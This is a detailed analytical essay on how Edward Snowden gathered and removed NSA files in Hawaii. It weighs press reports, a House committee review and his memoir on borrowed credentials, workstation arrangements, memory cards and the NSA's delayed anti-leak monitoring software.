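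Heartbeat brought Snowden documents from across the intelligence agencies, but that doesn't establish Venafi's conclusion that he needed no additional credentials. Snowden credits Heartbeat with "nearly all" of the documents he disclosed, so some came from elsewhere, and according to the employee, the certificate gave access to material that Snowden could not reach himself.

The certificate may still have limited Snowden somewhat. Administrators can often reset an ordinary password and log in as the user, and Techdirt's *You'd Think NSA Employees Would Know Better* (2013) mentions earlier press reports that Snowden had simply logged in as other employees. An administrator can't do this when logging in requires a secret key that only its owner can unlock, which may be why Snowden had to ask a colleague. That colleague became a witness and confessed within two weeks of the first news story,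 but Snowden had already taken the files.

Bauman's account is better evidence than the press reports about passwords, because it is a signed official statement and the employee's admission ended his career. The part about the captured password is less certain. The employee didn't know about the capture at the time, so the NSA must have learned of it in some other way, which Bauman did not identify. The Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden* (2014) reported that Snowden later used the password to download additional material, but Bauman wrote only of greater access. The Arkansas Democrat-Gazette (2014) pointed out that the memorandum did not make clear how much Snowden had collected before he used the password. Bauman also gave no date for the loan, so it could have happened while Snowden worked for Dell or for Booz Allen.

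### How many colleagues were involved, and why they agreed

Three months before the memorandum, Reuters had reported that Snowden got passwords from far more people. Its report, which Dawn reprinted, relies on two unnamed sources who gave different numbers. One, close to several government investigations, said the agency had questioned "a handful" of employees who gave Snowden their login details, and had removed them from their assignments. The other said Snowden "may have persuaded" between 20 and 25 colleagues by telling them he needed their passwords for his job as a systems administrator. Later coverage repeated the larger number less cautiously. A day after the Reuters report, Lemos (2013) wrote in *NSA Colleagues Reportedly Shared Passwords With Snowden* that Snowden had "convinced up to two dozen" employees.

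"A handful" fits the later evidence better. Bauman wrote that the case implicated three NSA affiliates, and it would be odd for the agency to tell Congress about three people if more than 20 had handed over passwords. Even three may be too many, because he did not say that the service member and the contractor had shared credentials. The House Intelligence Committee writes that Snowden asked "several" co-workers, but the readable text doesn't show how many agreed. The committee's account also isn't independent of Bauman's, since its footnote on the colleague who resigned cites his memorandum. The record therefore supports one colleague having lent his certificate, and perhaps a few others having done something similar.

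Reuters also got the chronology wrong, which affects the password story. It reported that Snowden worked at the Hawaii site for about a month in the spring of 2013, but that was only his time with Booz Allen. He was an analyst by then, so he could hardly have told colleagues that he needed their passwords to administer their computers. If he did say this, it was most likely during his year with Dell.

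Reuters and the committee both present the colleagues as unwitting, which is accurate about the leak, since Bauman wrote that the employee did not know Snowden meant to disclose anything. But the employee did know he was helping Snowden get around a restriction. Reuters had been unable to establish which rules the employees broke, but Bauman wrote that this employee had failed to comply with his security obligations by sharing his certificate. The rule worked only if staff were willing to refuse a request from the person who looked after their computers.

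Many people would not refuse a colleague who asked for their credentials. The Week's *Why it was easy for Edward Snowden to impersonate top NSA officials* quotes the observation that administrators customarily take on another user's identity, as they do when they take over someone's computer remotely. Lemos cites a report by the security company CyberArk that more than half of businesses let approved users share passwords. CyberArk sells products for managing accounts, so it had an interest in a worrying figure, but the habit is plainly common. The NSA's vetting may have made it worse. Steven Aftergood, a secrecy expert at the Federation of American Scientists, told Reuters that someone who has a clearance, and especially one who has passed a polygraph, is "presumed to be trustworthy". Staff who believe the agency has already screened out unreliable people have less reason to question a colleague's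 request.

### Borrowed and altered user profiles

NBC's report of August 2013 was the earliest of these accounts and has the least evidence behind it. According to Talking Points Memo's *Edward Snowden Impersonated NSA Officials To Access Some Docs*, the report cited an anonymous intelligence official who said the NSA's forensic investigation had found multiple instances in which Snowden opened documents by borrowing other employees' user profiles, the records that identify people on a network and determine what they may open. Officials added that an administrator like Snowden could create and modify profiles, but they did not accuse him of doing so.

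Other outlets made stronger claims when they repeated the story. The Week wrote that Snowden had reportedly created and modified profiles to get past the limits of his clearance. Hopkins, in *Edward Snowden accused of impersonating NSA officials*, attributed the impersonation claim to the NSA itself. According to the original report, the people whose profiles Snowden borrowed had clearances higher than Top Secret. The American system has no higher clearance level, so the officials probably meant that these people could open restricted compartments that Snowden could not.

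The accounts of borrowed profiles may refer to the same events that Bauman described. Anyone who logs in with a colleague's certificate appears on the network as that colleague, and the civilian employee had confessed more than two months before NBC's report. One captured password could account for all the "multiple instances". The unredacted parts of the House review don't mention altered profiles, although the committee had access to the NSA's findings and was willing to accuse Snowden. The redacted parts might mention them, but there is no good public evidence that he created or changed anyone's profile.

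Officials disagreed in 2013 about how much skill this took. A former official told NBC that investigators were learning every day "how brilliant" Snowden was. Three weeks later, an official told NPR that he "wasn't that clever". The loan of the certificate supports the second view, because it mainly required a willing colleague.

### Snowden's denial

Snowden responded to the Reuters report in an online Q&A in January 2014. According to Mediaite's *Snowden Holds Live Q&A on NSA, Obama's Reforms*, he was asked whether he had considered his co-workers' privacy while stealing their login details. He replied that Reuters was "simply wrong": "I never stole any passwords, nor did I trick an army of ..." DW's *Snowden live chat* noted that this was by far his shortest answer of the session. ABC News' *Edward Snowden Denies 'Stealing' NSA Co-Workers' Passwords* (2014) pointed out that Reuters had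 not directly accused him of stealing, since its sources said that colleagues had given him the passwords.

His answer conflicts with the figure of 20 to 25 people and with Bauman's account of the captured password, since secretly recording a colleague's password is stealing it in any ordinary sense. But Snowden could have given the same answer truthfully if he had borrowed a certificate from one colleague who knew that he lacked permission, because that would involve neither theft nor an army of colleagues. The answer also does not address the claim about altered profiles or the searches of personal drives, which an administrator can do without anyone's password. Snowden may not have chosen his words to leave these possibilities open, as the question was only about stolen logins.

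The memorandum reached the press three weeks later. Time's *NSA Memo Says Snowden Tricked Colleague to Get Password* took it as support for reports Snowden had denied. That reading is reasonable for one colleague but not for two dozen. An unnamed co-worker told Forbes that Snowden had not duped colleagues into handing over passwords, but a co-worker is unlikely to have known about every request he made.

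Snowden has also dismissed the House review as a whole. The Intercept's *Newly Declassified House Intel Report on Snowden Is "Rifled With Obvious Falsehoods"* (2016) reports that he tweeted the phrase in its title and cited Gellman's reporting. A general dismissal does little to answer particular accusations, and his memoir addresses neither the credentials nor the drives. Bauman's version is therefore better supported on the certificate.

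### What a borrowed login does to the logs

When Snowden used a colleague's certificate, the log would have recorded the colleague's name, and no one could tell from the name alone which of them had used it.

Investigators had to look for evidence outside the computer records. Softpedia's *NBC* reports that they searched for discrepancies between employees' real-world activities and the online activity on their profiles. Someone might, for instance, have used a profile to open documents while its owner was on holiday. Hopkins adds that they were still trying to determine which senior officials Snowden had impersonated. Comparing activities this way would miss any case where he used an account while its owner was at work in the same building, because the owner's movements would have been consistent with the log.

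Recording the terminal as well as the account would help detect misuse of a colleague's credentials. The employee's certificate was used at Snowden's terminal, and an automatic check for that combination might have flagged it the same day. Such a check would also produce false alarms, because people log in at one another's desks for ordinary reasons, particularly when an administrator is fixing something. The public record doesn't show whether the NSA had such a check.

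Borrowed logins also weaken controls that measure activity by account. A person with five logins can stay below a limit on how many files each account may fetch by dividing the work among them. Software that looks for unusual behaviour may also miss the activity if the borrowed account belongs to someone who normally reads those files.

The use of colleagues' passwords may also have slowed the damage assessment. According to the Reuters text in Dawn, the assessment went slowly because Snowden had obscured some electronic traces. The sources did not connect this with the passwords, but log entries under the wrong names would have helped obscure what he did. Softpedia repeats a stronger claim, that he left no logs, which is hard to reconcile with the forensic reconstruction that the House committee later cited.

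The log would show every file Snowden opened with the certificate as opened by the colleague who had lent him the login. That colleague would need other evidence to prove he had not opened the files himself.

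## Taking files off the network, at Dell and then at Booz Allen

The files Snowden copied, whether with a scraping tool or a colleague's certificate, were still on the NSA's computers. NSANet and JWICS are separate from the public internet, so he couldn't e-mail the files to a journalist. He had to put them on something portable and carry it out of the building. The House Intelligence Committee calls the bulk copying "Step 1", and redactions cover most of its description of what came next.

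Copying files inside the network and taking them out of the building need different controls. Copying can be controlled by limiting which files an account can open or how many it can fetch, but administrators often need exemptions from those limits. Removal can be controlled by restricting which computers can write to a memory card or disc, recording when they do, and having guards check people at the door. Hardly anyone at an intelligence agency needs to take files out of the building, so the agency can be much stricter about removal without getting in the way of people's work. In Hawaii, removal should have been easier to stop than copying. It was also the last step the NSA could have stopped, because it had no power over the copies once they were outside.

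### The move to thin clients

In 2012, NSA Hawaii was partway through replacing its thick clients, which are ordinary desktop computers, with thin clients. A thin client is a terminal that only displays a virtual desktop, while the computing and storage happen on central servers.

Thin clients have some security advantages. The files stay in the server room, so nobody can keep a private collection on the disk of a desk computer. The site can also apply the same rules to every virtual desktop instead of relying on the settings of hundreds of separate machines.

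But the site had recently bought many desktop computers. To avoid the cost of new terminals, it used some of them like thin clients, an arrangement known as "thin-on-thick". The user worked in a virtual desktop and was supposed to use the physical computer only to run it. According to the committee, this gave the site some of the benefits of thin clients, including uniform security policies. Unlike a true thin client, the machine still had its own disk and ports.

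Snowden asked for a thin-on-thick workstation in late August 2012, about six weeks after his first mass download by the committee's dating. In explaining why this helped him, the committee wrote that the NSA logged everything users did on thick clients while they were connected to the network, and that Snowden knew this. The next sentence concerns auditing controls, but a redaction cuts off the explanation there. One footnote gives a clue to what is missing, as it cites an NSA paper titled "Purpose of Functioning CD-ROM and USB Drive".

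These fragments suggest that the NSA's rules and logs covered the network and the virtual desktop but not everything the physical machine could do. That is a guess, and the redacted text may describe some other weakness. The committee never interviewed Snowden, so it could only infer what he knew about the logging. That inference is safe, though, because an administrator at the site would almost certainly have known about the logging.

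Nobody had an obvious reason to refuse Snowden's request for a thin-on-thick workstation. The committee explains in a footnote that he did not need special approval because these machines were already common at the site. An approval rule might not have helped anyway, because the committee found no evidence that the NSA knew about the vulnerability. If the machines were common, many other desks in the tunnel presumably had the same vulnerability.

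The request may also help date the first removal, which the committee places "in the summer of 2012". If Snowden needed the new workstation to get files out, he must have started within a few weeks of asking for it. But he may have had another method before then, and the committee may sometimes write "removing" when it means copying.

### The old computers in the memoir

Snowden's memoir also mentions a computer on which he could handle the files more freely, but describes it differently. According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, he wanted to sort his collection before giving it to anyone and discard irrelevant files and those containing "legitimate secrets", which was difficult on computers the NSA monitored. He found an old Dell desktop in a forgotten corner and, "under the guise of compatibility testing", moved the files onto old machines like it. Compatibility testing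 means checking that software works on different equipment, a normal task for an administrator. On the old computers he could search and organise the files as much as he wanted, as long as he was careful.

*Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* suggests that this was the thin-on-thick workstation. The dates fit, since the essay puts the start of his preparations in August 2012. Both accounts also describe an ordinary desktop computer that gave him more freedom than the monitored machines. But this is the reviewer's inference, and neither Snowden nor the committee has confirmed it.

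Several details suggest that the committee's workstation was not one of the old computers Snowden describes. The committee writes that he requested a workstation for his desk, whereas his account has him finding computers in a corner. It also describes the site's desktops as recently purchased, while Snowden calls his machines old and refers to more than one. Shortform's *PDF Summary*, a study guide to the memoir, adds that the old computers were not connected to the NSA's main networks. A workstation used as a thin client needs a network connection for its ordinary work. The same machine could have been connected only some of the time, which might be why the committee specifies that the logging applied "while connected to the network".

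Snowden may also have used two kinds of machine, one to get the files off the servers and another to sort them. The evidence is too thin to choose between these possibilities. In any case, the NSA closely recorded activity on its network, but he was able to work on a computer where that record was incomplete or absent. If the memoir is right, a better inventory would have helped, because a discarded desktop that can still hold classified files needs regular checks and someone responsible for it. If the committee is right, the machine was already on the inventory and in normal use, and the NSA would have had to find the flaw in the arrangement.

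### Thumb drives and memory cards

Within days of Snowden identifying himself, the Los Angeles Times' *Snowden smuggled out data on thumb drive, officials say* (2013) reported the first official explanation of how the files left the building. Unnamed US officials said he had used a thumb drive, and one said investigators knew how many documents he had downloaded and which server they came from.

The NSA was supposed to have banned thumb drives and other portable storage. The Defense Department, which the NSA is part of, prohibited them on classified computers after it discovered malicious software on its classified network in October 2008. Investigators traced the infection to a corrupted thumb drive and suspected Russian intelligence. The department disabled many of the external drives on its computers. The ban was originally meant to keep hostile software out, but it also made it harder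 to take files away.

A former NSA official told the Los Angeles Times that there were always exceptions to the restrictions on thumb drives, particularly for network administrators. People with special permission could use them, he said, "but when you use one, people always look at you funny". Suspicion from colleagues is a weak safeguard for the staff who could reach the most files. Administrators may need portable storage to install software or repair a machine that has lost its connection. But the exception meant that a colleague who saw an administrator with a thumb drive would have had to ask whether its use was permitted.

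A security specialist who had worked on classified networks told The Washington Times (2013) that Snowden should not have been able to exceed his access or use a USB drive without setting off alarms. He spoke anonymously, and the newspaper did not mention any inside knowledge of the case, so his remark is best read as describing normal practice. The NSA's practice was looser. GBH reported that some of the agency's computers still had usable USB ports in June 2013, and that the agency moved them into areas under two-person control only after the leaks.

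According to *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record*, Snowden remembers copying the files onto mini- and micro-SD cards, the kind used in cameras and phones. A single card could take up to eight hours to fill, and he had to repeat the process several times. The cards passed the building's security checks. At home, he moved the files to a larger drive and encrypted them.

The difference between a thumb drive and a memory card may be trivial, since an official talking to a reporter could easily have called any small storage device a thumb drive. Snowden also packed several thumb drives of NSA documents for his flight to Hong Kong, and the officials may have had those in mind. Three months later, the officials who spoke to GBH refused to say how he took files out of his workplace, citing the continuing investigation. The committee refers only to "removable media" in the text that is still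 legible. Snowden is the only named source for the cards, but he has no obvious reason to lie about them.

The copying time matters more than the type of device. If Snowden is right, a computer at the site spent eight hours writing classified files to a card, and did so more than once. Software that recorded every file written to portable storage would have had plenty of time to raise an alert, while guards at the exit had only a few moments to find a card the size of a fingernail. An organisation that can afford to improve only one of these controls should improve the monitoring on its computers.

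The slow copying also gives some indication of how much Snowden took. The main archive that Gellman received was 8 gigabytes, and many memory cards on sale in 2012 held more. Several full cards would therefore suggest that Snowden took home more than he gave to Gellman and Poitras. But his memoir gives no total, and he may have used small cards.

According to the committee, Snowden used his desk in the old tunnel to remove files, even after his job had moved to the new Rochefort Building. The NSA had said when the new building opened that some work would continue at the original centre, so the tunnel still had staff, computers and a network connection. Some early coverage wrongly focused on the new building, which cost $358 million. The Los Angeles Times' *Edward Snowden shows evolution of smuggling secrets* described its fences, barbed wire and massive gates, and asked how anyone could have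 sneaked even an innocuous device out of it.

### Whether thin clients made the theft easy

In August 2013, NBC News reported that thin clients had been the main weakness. beSpacific's *NBC Reports* quotes the story as saying that Snowden exploited "a gaping hole in an antiquated security system" with nothing more elaborate than some thumb drives. His thin client in Hawaii gave him direct access to the servers at NSA headquarters in Fort Meade, Maryland, 5,000 miles away. emptywheel's *As with Manning Leak, Snowden Leak Reveals DOD Doesn't Protect Security* (2013) quotes a source in the story who described the set-up as 2003 technology.

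This is nearly the reverse of the committee's account. In 2012 the thin clients were the new equipment, and the site was installing them partly to make its security rules uniform. The committee blames the ordinary desktops used in their place. NBC's sources may have heard that the investigation was looking at something called "thin-on-thick", and either they or NBC may have simplified this to "thin client". Most readers, and probably some officials, would have taken the two terms to mean the same thing.

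Snowden's later movements are good evidence against NBC's version. According to the House Intelligence Committee, his Booz Allen desk had no thin-on-thick workstation, and he had to go back to his old one to remove files. The committee doesn't say what kind of computer he had at the new desk, but he could read plenty of documents on it and apparently couldn't use it to take files out. If it was a true thin client, the technology that NBC blamed kept him from removing files at that desk.

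NBC's point about distance is better supported. Central storage lets people in Hawaii open files in Maryland, and emptywheel notes that the time difference would have let Snowden use the Fort Meade computers after most of their users had gone home. But neither depends on thin clients, because a thick client with a network connection and the same login could have reached the same servers. *How Snowden got the NSA documents* (l33tdawg, 2013), a post on a computer-security news site, called NBC's focus on the terminals a red herring, and the criticism is fair on this point.

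In NBC's report, an intelligence official said that administrators' actions went largely unaudited, because "at certain levels, you are the audit". This is plausible, since administrators often maintain the logging systems. Another source called Snowden a "ghost user" whose sign-ons and file access were difficult to trace. That description is overstated if it means he left no evidence. Three weeks later, Lonny Anderson, the NSA's chief technology officer, told GBH that the agency had "an extremely good idea" of what data Snowden had reached and how. Anderson had a reputation to protect, but he spoke on the record, and the forensic work that the committee cites supports his claim.

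### The analyst job at Booz Allen

By March 2013, Snowden had been removing files for about six months and had contacted Greenwald and Poitras. He then gave up his administrator's job. He started at Booz Allen on 30 March, attended a two-week training course at Fort Meade, and worked in the Rochefort Building from mid-April to mid-May.

The sources give the job different titles. The committee calls him a "SIGINT Development Analyst" (SIGINT, or signals intelligence, is the interception of communications). Dark Reading's *Snowden's Real Job* quotes the video in which he revealed himself, where he said he had been an "infrastructure analyst". Both titles probably describe the same work, studying foreign networks and hackers for the watch centre. In Fresh Air's *Edward Snowden Speaks Out*, a 2019 interview, Snowden said that infrastructure analysts sometimes needed to identify who was using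 an anonymous machine, and that the NSA might hack the machine and switch on its webcam to do so.

The committee writes that the new job gave Snowden access to more documents on NSA networks, and that he later removed many of them. An administrator can reach the files on the servers he looks after, but he has no reason to have a login for the tools that search intercepted communications, which an analyst needs every day. When Snowden changed jobs, he gave up an administrator's powers but gained an analyst's permissions, and he still had the files he had already collected.

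Snowden has given several reasons for moving to Booz Allen. The earliest he gave was access to the NSA's lists of hacked machines, reported in the South China Morning Post's *Snowden sought Booz Allen job to gather evidence on NSA surveillance* in June 2013. When the reporter asked whether he had gone to the company specifically to gather evidence, he replied, "Correct on Booz." He said that in April, while working there, he had obtained the documents he showed the newspaper.

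Greenwald gave a different reason in his 2014 book, *No Place to Hide*. As *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* summarises it, Snowden wanted the NSA's raw surveillance repositories, which held the intercepted messages themselves, to complete his picture of the agency's spying. He gave Gellman about 22,000 collection reports from 2009 to 2012, which contained roughly 160,000 e-mails and instant messages. *The Washington Post* found that nine out of ten account holders were not the NSA's targets, and that nearly half were Americans.

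In his memoir, Snowden stresses XKEYSCORE, the NSA's search system for intercepted internet traffic. He had read about the agency's programmes and wanted to see how analysts used them: "Was there anyone this machine could not surveil?" The system sends an analyst's query to the agency's many data storage sites around the world, and each site searches its own data and returns any matches. Snowden described it to Fresh Air as "Google for spies" and said an analyst could look up anyone's phone number or e-mail address. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* objects that a search can find only traffic the NSA has already intercepted, so it is wrong to say that everyone's communications were in the system.

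These reasons are compatible, because the same job could have given Snowden all three kinds of access. The differences in emphasis probably reflect the audience. A Hong Kong newspaper was most interested in the hacking of Chinese computers, and Snowden was hoping for protection in Hong Kong at the time. By 2019, he was writing for readers who worried about their own privacy. The collection reports show that he obtained raw intercepts, but they can't show that he planned to when he applied.

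Access seems unlikely to have been his only motive throughout his search for a new post. In the autumn of 2012, the NSA's hacking unit offered him a job that presumably involved lists of hacked machines. According to the House Intelligence Committee, the job would have paid around $70,000, and he thought he deserved a grade that paid nearly $120,000. Six months later, he joined Booz Allen at a salary rate of $122,000, according to a company statement quoted by New Hampshire Public Radio (2013). If he had wanted only access, the lower salary should not have mattered.

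But Snowden's plans may have changed by 2013, because he first wrote to Greenwald in December 2012. He said in an online chat that he had taken pay cuts to pursue particular work and that "Booz was not the most I've been paid", according to the South China Morning Post. CNN (2013) noted that the salary Booz Allen gave was well below the $200,000 in earlier reports, which may have been his pay in a previous job. The offer from the hacking unit casts doubt on his motives in 2012, but not necessarily in 2013.

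Whatever his other motives, Snowden says he chose the job for the access it would give him. Neither the NSA nor Booz Allen could have learned this by comparing his permissions with his duties, because an analyst in the watch centre had a legitimate need for XKEYSCORE. The need-to-know rule limits what a person in a given job may read, but it does little to stop someone from applying for the job in order to read that material.

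### Returning to the old desk

At Booz Allen, Snowden had access to more files but, according to the committee, could not take them off the network from his new desk. He returned after hours to the tunnel and removed them from his old workstation. The committee notes that his new job did not require him to visit the building, so he had no reason to be there except to remove documents. It doesn't say how many times he went.

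For this to work, he must still have been able to enter the tunnel, the workstation must still have been at his old desk, and some login must still have worked on it. The readable text doesn't explain any of the three. Entry is the easiest to understand, because he had only moved from one NSA contractor to another at the same site, and staff with business in both buildings may have carried badges that opened both. The workstation is more puzzling, since a departing administrator's computer would normally go to his successor or back into storage.

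He may have logged in with his new analyst account. A thin client, or a desktop that imitates one, shows the signed-in user's virtual desktop from the server, so he may have been able to use that account at his old desk. In that case, he would still have had the machine but no longer his administrator's privileges. *Review of Snowden's book Permanent Record* raises the other possibility, that he could still use those privileges. An NSA record of which account he used on those evenings would show which is correct, but the agency has not published one.

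Wheeler found a possible sign, in one of the most important documents, that Snowden had kept administrator privileges after changing jobs. emptywheel's *How Did Booz Employee Analyst-Trainee Edward Snowden Get the Verizon 215 Order?* examines the secret court order that required the telephone company Verizon to hand over its customers' call records, which was the subject of Greenwald's first story. The order dates from late April 2013, several weeks after Snowden had stopped being an administrator, and it concerned a counterterrorism programme unrelated to his work on hackers. Wheeler thought the most likely explanation was that someone had been slow to downgrade his access. She noted that a stamp on the document bears an earlier date, 12 April, which she believed was his last day at Fort Meade. He was already in the new job by then.

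Officials disagreed about how hard the order was to obtain. In June 2013, some told the Los Angeles Times that they still didn't know how Snowden had copied it, and that a low-level employee would not normally have been able to. In September, officials told GBH that the documents he leaked, including court orders, had all been in a file-sharing area on the NSA's internal website. Anyone with a Top Secret clearance and access to compartmented intelligence could open that area. If the later account is right, Snowden could have found the order with an ordinary analyst's login.

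The later account is probably better, because the officials had three more months to investigate. But it generalizes about a very large number of documents, and the Verizon order could be an exception. Snowden could also have used a colleague's credentials, or Heartbeat might have kept collecting new documents after he left the post. The order therefore shows that he obtained a highly sensitive document after changing jobs, but it is only weak evidence that he still had administrator powers.

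Permissions often outlast the job they were granted for. When someone leaves an organisation, the personnel office has a list of things to collect and accounts to close. Someone who changes jobs inside it still needs a badge, a login and an e-mail address, and the new manager's first concern is to add whatever is missing. Leaving the old permissions in place inconveniences nobody. A commenter on Wheeler's post described returning to a company's work-order system after a year and a half and finding the original permissions still there, along with those for the new job.

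Snowden's move may have been especially easy to mishandle because it was from one contractor to another. Only the NSA could see that the employee who had left Dell and the one who had joined Booz Allen were the same person, still on its network at the same site. An automatic rule that cancelled all his permissions on his last day at Dell, and made Booz Allen request new ones, would have removed any leftover privileges. But he could still have used the old workstation with his new login unless the site had also reclaimed the machine.

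The evening visits also gave the NSA a chance to notice him. A badge reader records who enters a building and when, though the public record doesn't show what the tunnel's system recorded. By comparing those entries with a current list of who worked there, the NSA would have found an analyst who kept coming back after hours. Some of the visits might have been innocent, for example to help the person who took over his job. But he no longer administered the site's computers, so he couldn't use the excuse of routine maintenance that had satisfied his colleagues in 2012.

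### The discovery of his absence

On 15 May 2013, Snowden told his Booz Allen supervisor that he needed two weeks of unpaid leave to return to the mainland for medical reasons. The supervisor recalled that Snowden had said he had epilepsy. Four days later, Snowden left for Hong Kong. In the readable parts of its report, the committee does not mention any alert about his departure, his unexplained visits to the tunnel or the files he had removed.

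Snowden's leave ended on Friday, 31 May. When he failed to return on Monday, 3 June, Booz Allen began looking for him. The company reported him to the NSA's Office of Security on Wednesday, 5 June, seventeen days after he had left Hawaii. The two-day delay is unsurprising, because an employee with a medical condition might be in hospital and nothing public gave the company reason to suspect a leak.

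Greenwald published his first story the same day. The committee doesn't say whether Booz Allen's report reached the NSA before or after the story appeared, but the files were already out of the agency's control by then. Booz Allen dismissed Snowden on 10 June, the day after he identified himself.

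## Why the Hawaii site lacked activity monitoring, and whether it would have caught him

As far as the public record shows, no computer alert led the NSA to Snowden during the ten months he was collecting files. Officials later said this was because the agency was still installing software to detect this kind of activity and had not yet installed it in Hawaii. They also said the software would almost certainly have caught him at headquarters. The explanation about Hawaii has reasonable support, but the claim about headquarters is much more doubtful, because the software would have had to distinguish his private copying from the copying he did for his job.

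### The missing software

The fullest account of the missing monitoring software is a Reuters report of 18 October 2013, published in Dawn as *NSA delayed anti-leak software at base where Snowden worked* (2013). Current and former officials said the NSA had failed to install its most up-to-date anti-leak software at the Hawaii site before Snowden began working there. Other government facilities had already begun to install software of this type. A division of the defence contractor Raytheon made the NSA's version.

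The programme was a response to Chelsea Manning's leak to WikiLeaks in 2010. President Barack Obama ordered agencies to tighten access to classified information, and in December 2010 the White House created a task force to work out how. The measures announced for the intelligence agencies included an automated audit system that would monitor what users did on all classified computers and "detect unusual behavior".

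Reuters did not name the Raytheon product or list its functions, but most activity monitoring works similarly. A small program, usually called an agent, runs on each computer and records events such as logins, opened files, print jobs and USB drives being plugged in. Some products also take pictures of the screen. The agent sends its records to a central server, which checks them against fixed rules (nobody may write to a memory card) or the user's normal behaviour (an account that normally opens forty files a day has just opened four thousand). If something looks wrong, the server alerts security staff, who decide whether to investigate.

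Reuters said the software was meant to spot attempts by "unauthorized people" to access or download data. That would have been little use against Snowden, whose own login could open most of what he copied. The White House's phrase about unusual behaviour is closer to what the NSA needed. So is a New York Times description quoted by Common Dreams (2013), which said the missing software would have let the agency see which parts of its systems each employee was exploring at a particular moment.

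The software sends records from each desk to the server, and the network capacity this uses depends on what it records. Suppose, with invented figures, that a site has 1,000 users and that each generates 10,000 log entries of 500 bytes in an eight-hour day. That adds up to 5 gigabytes, and sending it as it accumulates takes about 1.4 megabits per second, which hardly any office would notice. If the software also saves a 200-kilobyte screenshot from each user every ten seconds, the daily total rises to about 580 gigabytes, which takes about 160 megabits per second all day. That could be a serious problem on a long-distance link that people also need for their work.

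### The bandwidth explanation

One official told Reuters that the main reason for the delay was that the Hawaii site lacked the bandwidth to install the software comfortably and make sure it worked. Officials said the same problem had slowed the intelligence agencies in general, which were behind other parts of government, including the Defense Department. Time's *NSA Didn’t Have Latest Anti-Leak Software Installed at Snowden Site* repeated the explanation from the Reuters report, so for Hawaii it still depends on one unnamed official.

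It is still believable. Administrators on the NSA's networks had wget partly because connections were unreliable, and Snowden says he designed Heartbeat to keep the site working if its link to headquarters failed. Both points concern reliability more than capacity, but they suggest that the remote site had a strained connection.

The NSA could also have paid for a bigger connection or set the software to record less. It could have put the server in Hawaii and sent only the alerts to Maryland, although it would then have needed equipment and trained staff on the island. The agency had recently paid for an expensive new building there. The official's explanation is therefore best read as meaning that monitoring in Hawaii was possible, but the agency put it off because it was expensive or inconvenient.

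Reuters left some doubt about which building had the shortage. It dated Snowden's arrival to the spring of 2013, when he joined Booz Allen and worked in the new building. By then he had been downloading files in the old tunnel for about eight months. The two buildings may have shared a connection to the mainland, in which case it hardly matters which one Reuters meant. But if the shortage was in the tunnel itself, the NSA may have been reluctant to spend money on a place that most of its staff had left.

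An NSA spokeswoman declined to discuss the schedule for Hawaii but told Reuters that the agency opens facilities "only after we have met all of the necessary regulatory, statutory, and infrastructure requirements". Her statement doesn't contradict the officials, since the new building could have met every requirement for opening if monitoring software was not yet one of them. It also doesn't cover the tunnel, which had been in use for decades. She conceded that Snowden's disclosures had forced the agency to speed up its security work.

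### The schedule for installing it

No public document gives the NSA's plan for installing the software or the date Hawaii was due to get it. The work seems to have been slow everywhere. One official told Reuters that congressional oversight committees had repeatedly complained to the administration about the pace. James Lewis, a computer expert at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had talked extensively with intelligence officials about the case. He told Sanger and Schmitt of The New York Times that the NSA had the solution but "simply didn't push it out fast enough".

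An official familiar with Snowden's activities was more forgiving, and told them that "some place had to be last". That is true of any site-by-site installation, but it doesn't explain why the agency didn't install monitoring earlier at a site where administrators could open so much of its material. The NSA's offices shared a network, so someone at an unmonitored site could read files belonging to monitored ones. Monitoring nine sites out of ten would therefore have protected much less than nine-tenths of the files.

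Hawaii may not have been the last site to get monitoring software. Reporting on Clapper's testimony to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 11 February 2014, Sanger and Schmitt wrote in *Spy Chief Says Snowden Took Advantage of 'Perfect Storm' of Security Lapses* (2014) that the technology to prevent another theft on this scale was still not fully in place. A longer version of their article, preserved by News Sniffer, adds that some NSA locations still lacked software that could detect mass downloads. The transcript in the committee's *Testimony on Current and Future Worldwide Threats to the National Security* (2014) is less specific. In his answer about preventing another Snowden, Clapper said that the agencies were "going to proliferate deployment of auditing and monitoring capabilities". If the newspaper's reading is right, either Hawaii still lacked the software eight months after the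 leak, or other sites were getting it later than Hawaii.

Congress set the clearest deadline on record, but only after the leaks. The House Intelligence Committee reports that it directed the Director of National Intelligence to fully implement the president's insider-threat standards on Top Secret networks at the NSA and six other agencies by 1 October 2014. That was nearly four years after the White House announced the monitoring programme and sixteen months after Greenwald's first story.

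### Whether Snowden chose Hawaii for the gap

Investigators could not tell Sanger and Schmitt whether Snowden ended up at a poorly defended site by chance or sought a job there because he knew it had not received the upgrade. "He was either very lucky or very strategic," an intelligence official said. Nothing published since has settled the question.

The strategic version is right only if Snowden was planning to take files before he moved to Hawaii in March 2012. The unredacted parts of the House review contain no evidence that he was. They describe the post as similar to the work he had done for Dell over the previous three years, and he says in his memoir that his search began after he arrived. His statement is weak evidence by itself, but he had an ordinary professional reason to take the job.

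The official also left out a third possibility, that Snowden came to Hawaii for unrelated reasons, noticed that the monitoring was missing and took advantage of it. Someone who maintains a site's computers soon learns what software runs on them, so he would already have known how little the site could detect when he looked for a new post in early 2013. But he had other reasons for wanting the Booz Allen job, and nobody has shown that weak monitoring was one of them.

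### Records that nobody was reading

Although the Hawaii site lacked monitoring software, the NSA's networks logged what users did on ordinary desktops, according to the House committee. Monitoring requires a person or a program to examine such logs soon enough to act on them. Officials and outside experts told Sanger and Schmitt that no one in Hawaii was looking inside the system for activity that was hard to explain. The logs helped investigators in the summer of 2013, when Snowden was already in Hong Kong or Moscow.

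This weakens the bandwidth explanation. Monitoring doesn't have to be immediate to be useful. The site could have sent its text logs to Maryland overnight, when few people were using the connection, or shipped them on a disc once a week. The committee says the mass downloading began on 12 July 2012, more than forty weeks before Snowden left. Weekly reviews would not have prevented the first downloads, but they would have given the agency more than forty chances to notice the pattern.

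The logs also had gaps. In December 2013, investigators had spent "hundreds and hundreds of man-hours" on a reconstruction and still did not know everything Snowden had taken, according to a Times article quoted by Common Dreams. Lonny Anderson had claimed earlier that the agency knew what data Snowden had accessed. Both could be true, since Snowden may not have taken every file he accessed.

The officials who spoke to the Times gave two other reasons for the difficulty. They said Snowden had logged in with other employees' passwords and had hacked firewalls that closed off parts of the system. At least one colleague's confession partly supports the password claim. The firewall claim has less support. The House committee, which had access to the NSA's findings, wrote that none of his methods of gathering files required advanced computer skills, and the unredacted part of its report doesn't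 mention firewalls.

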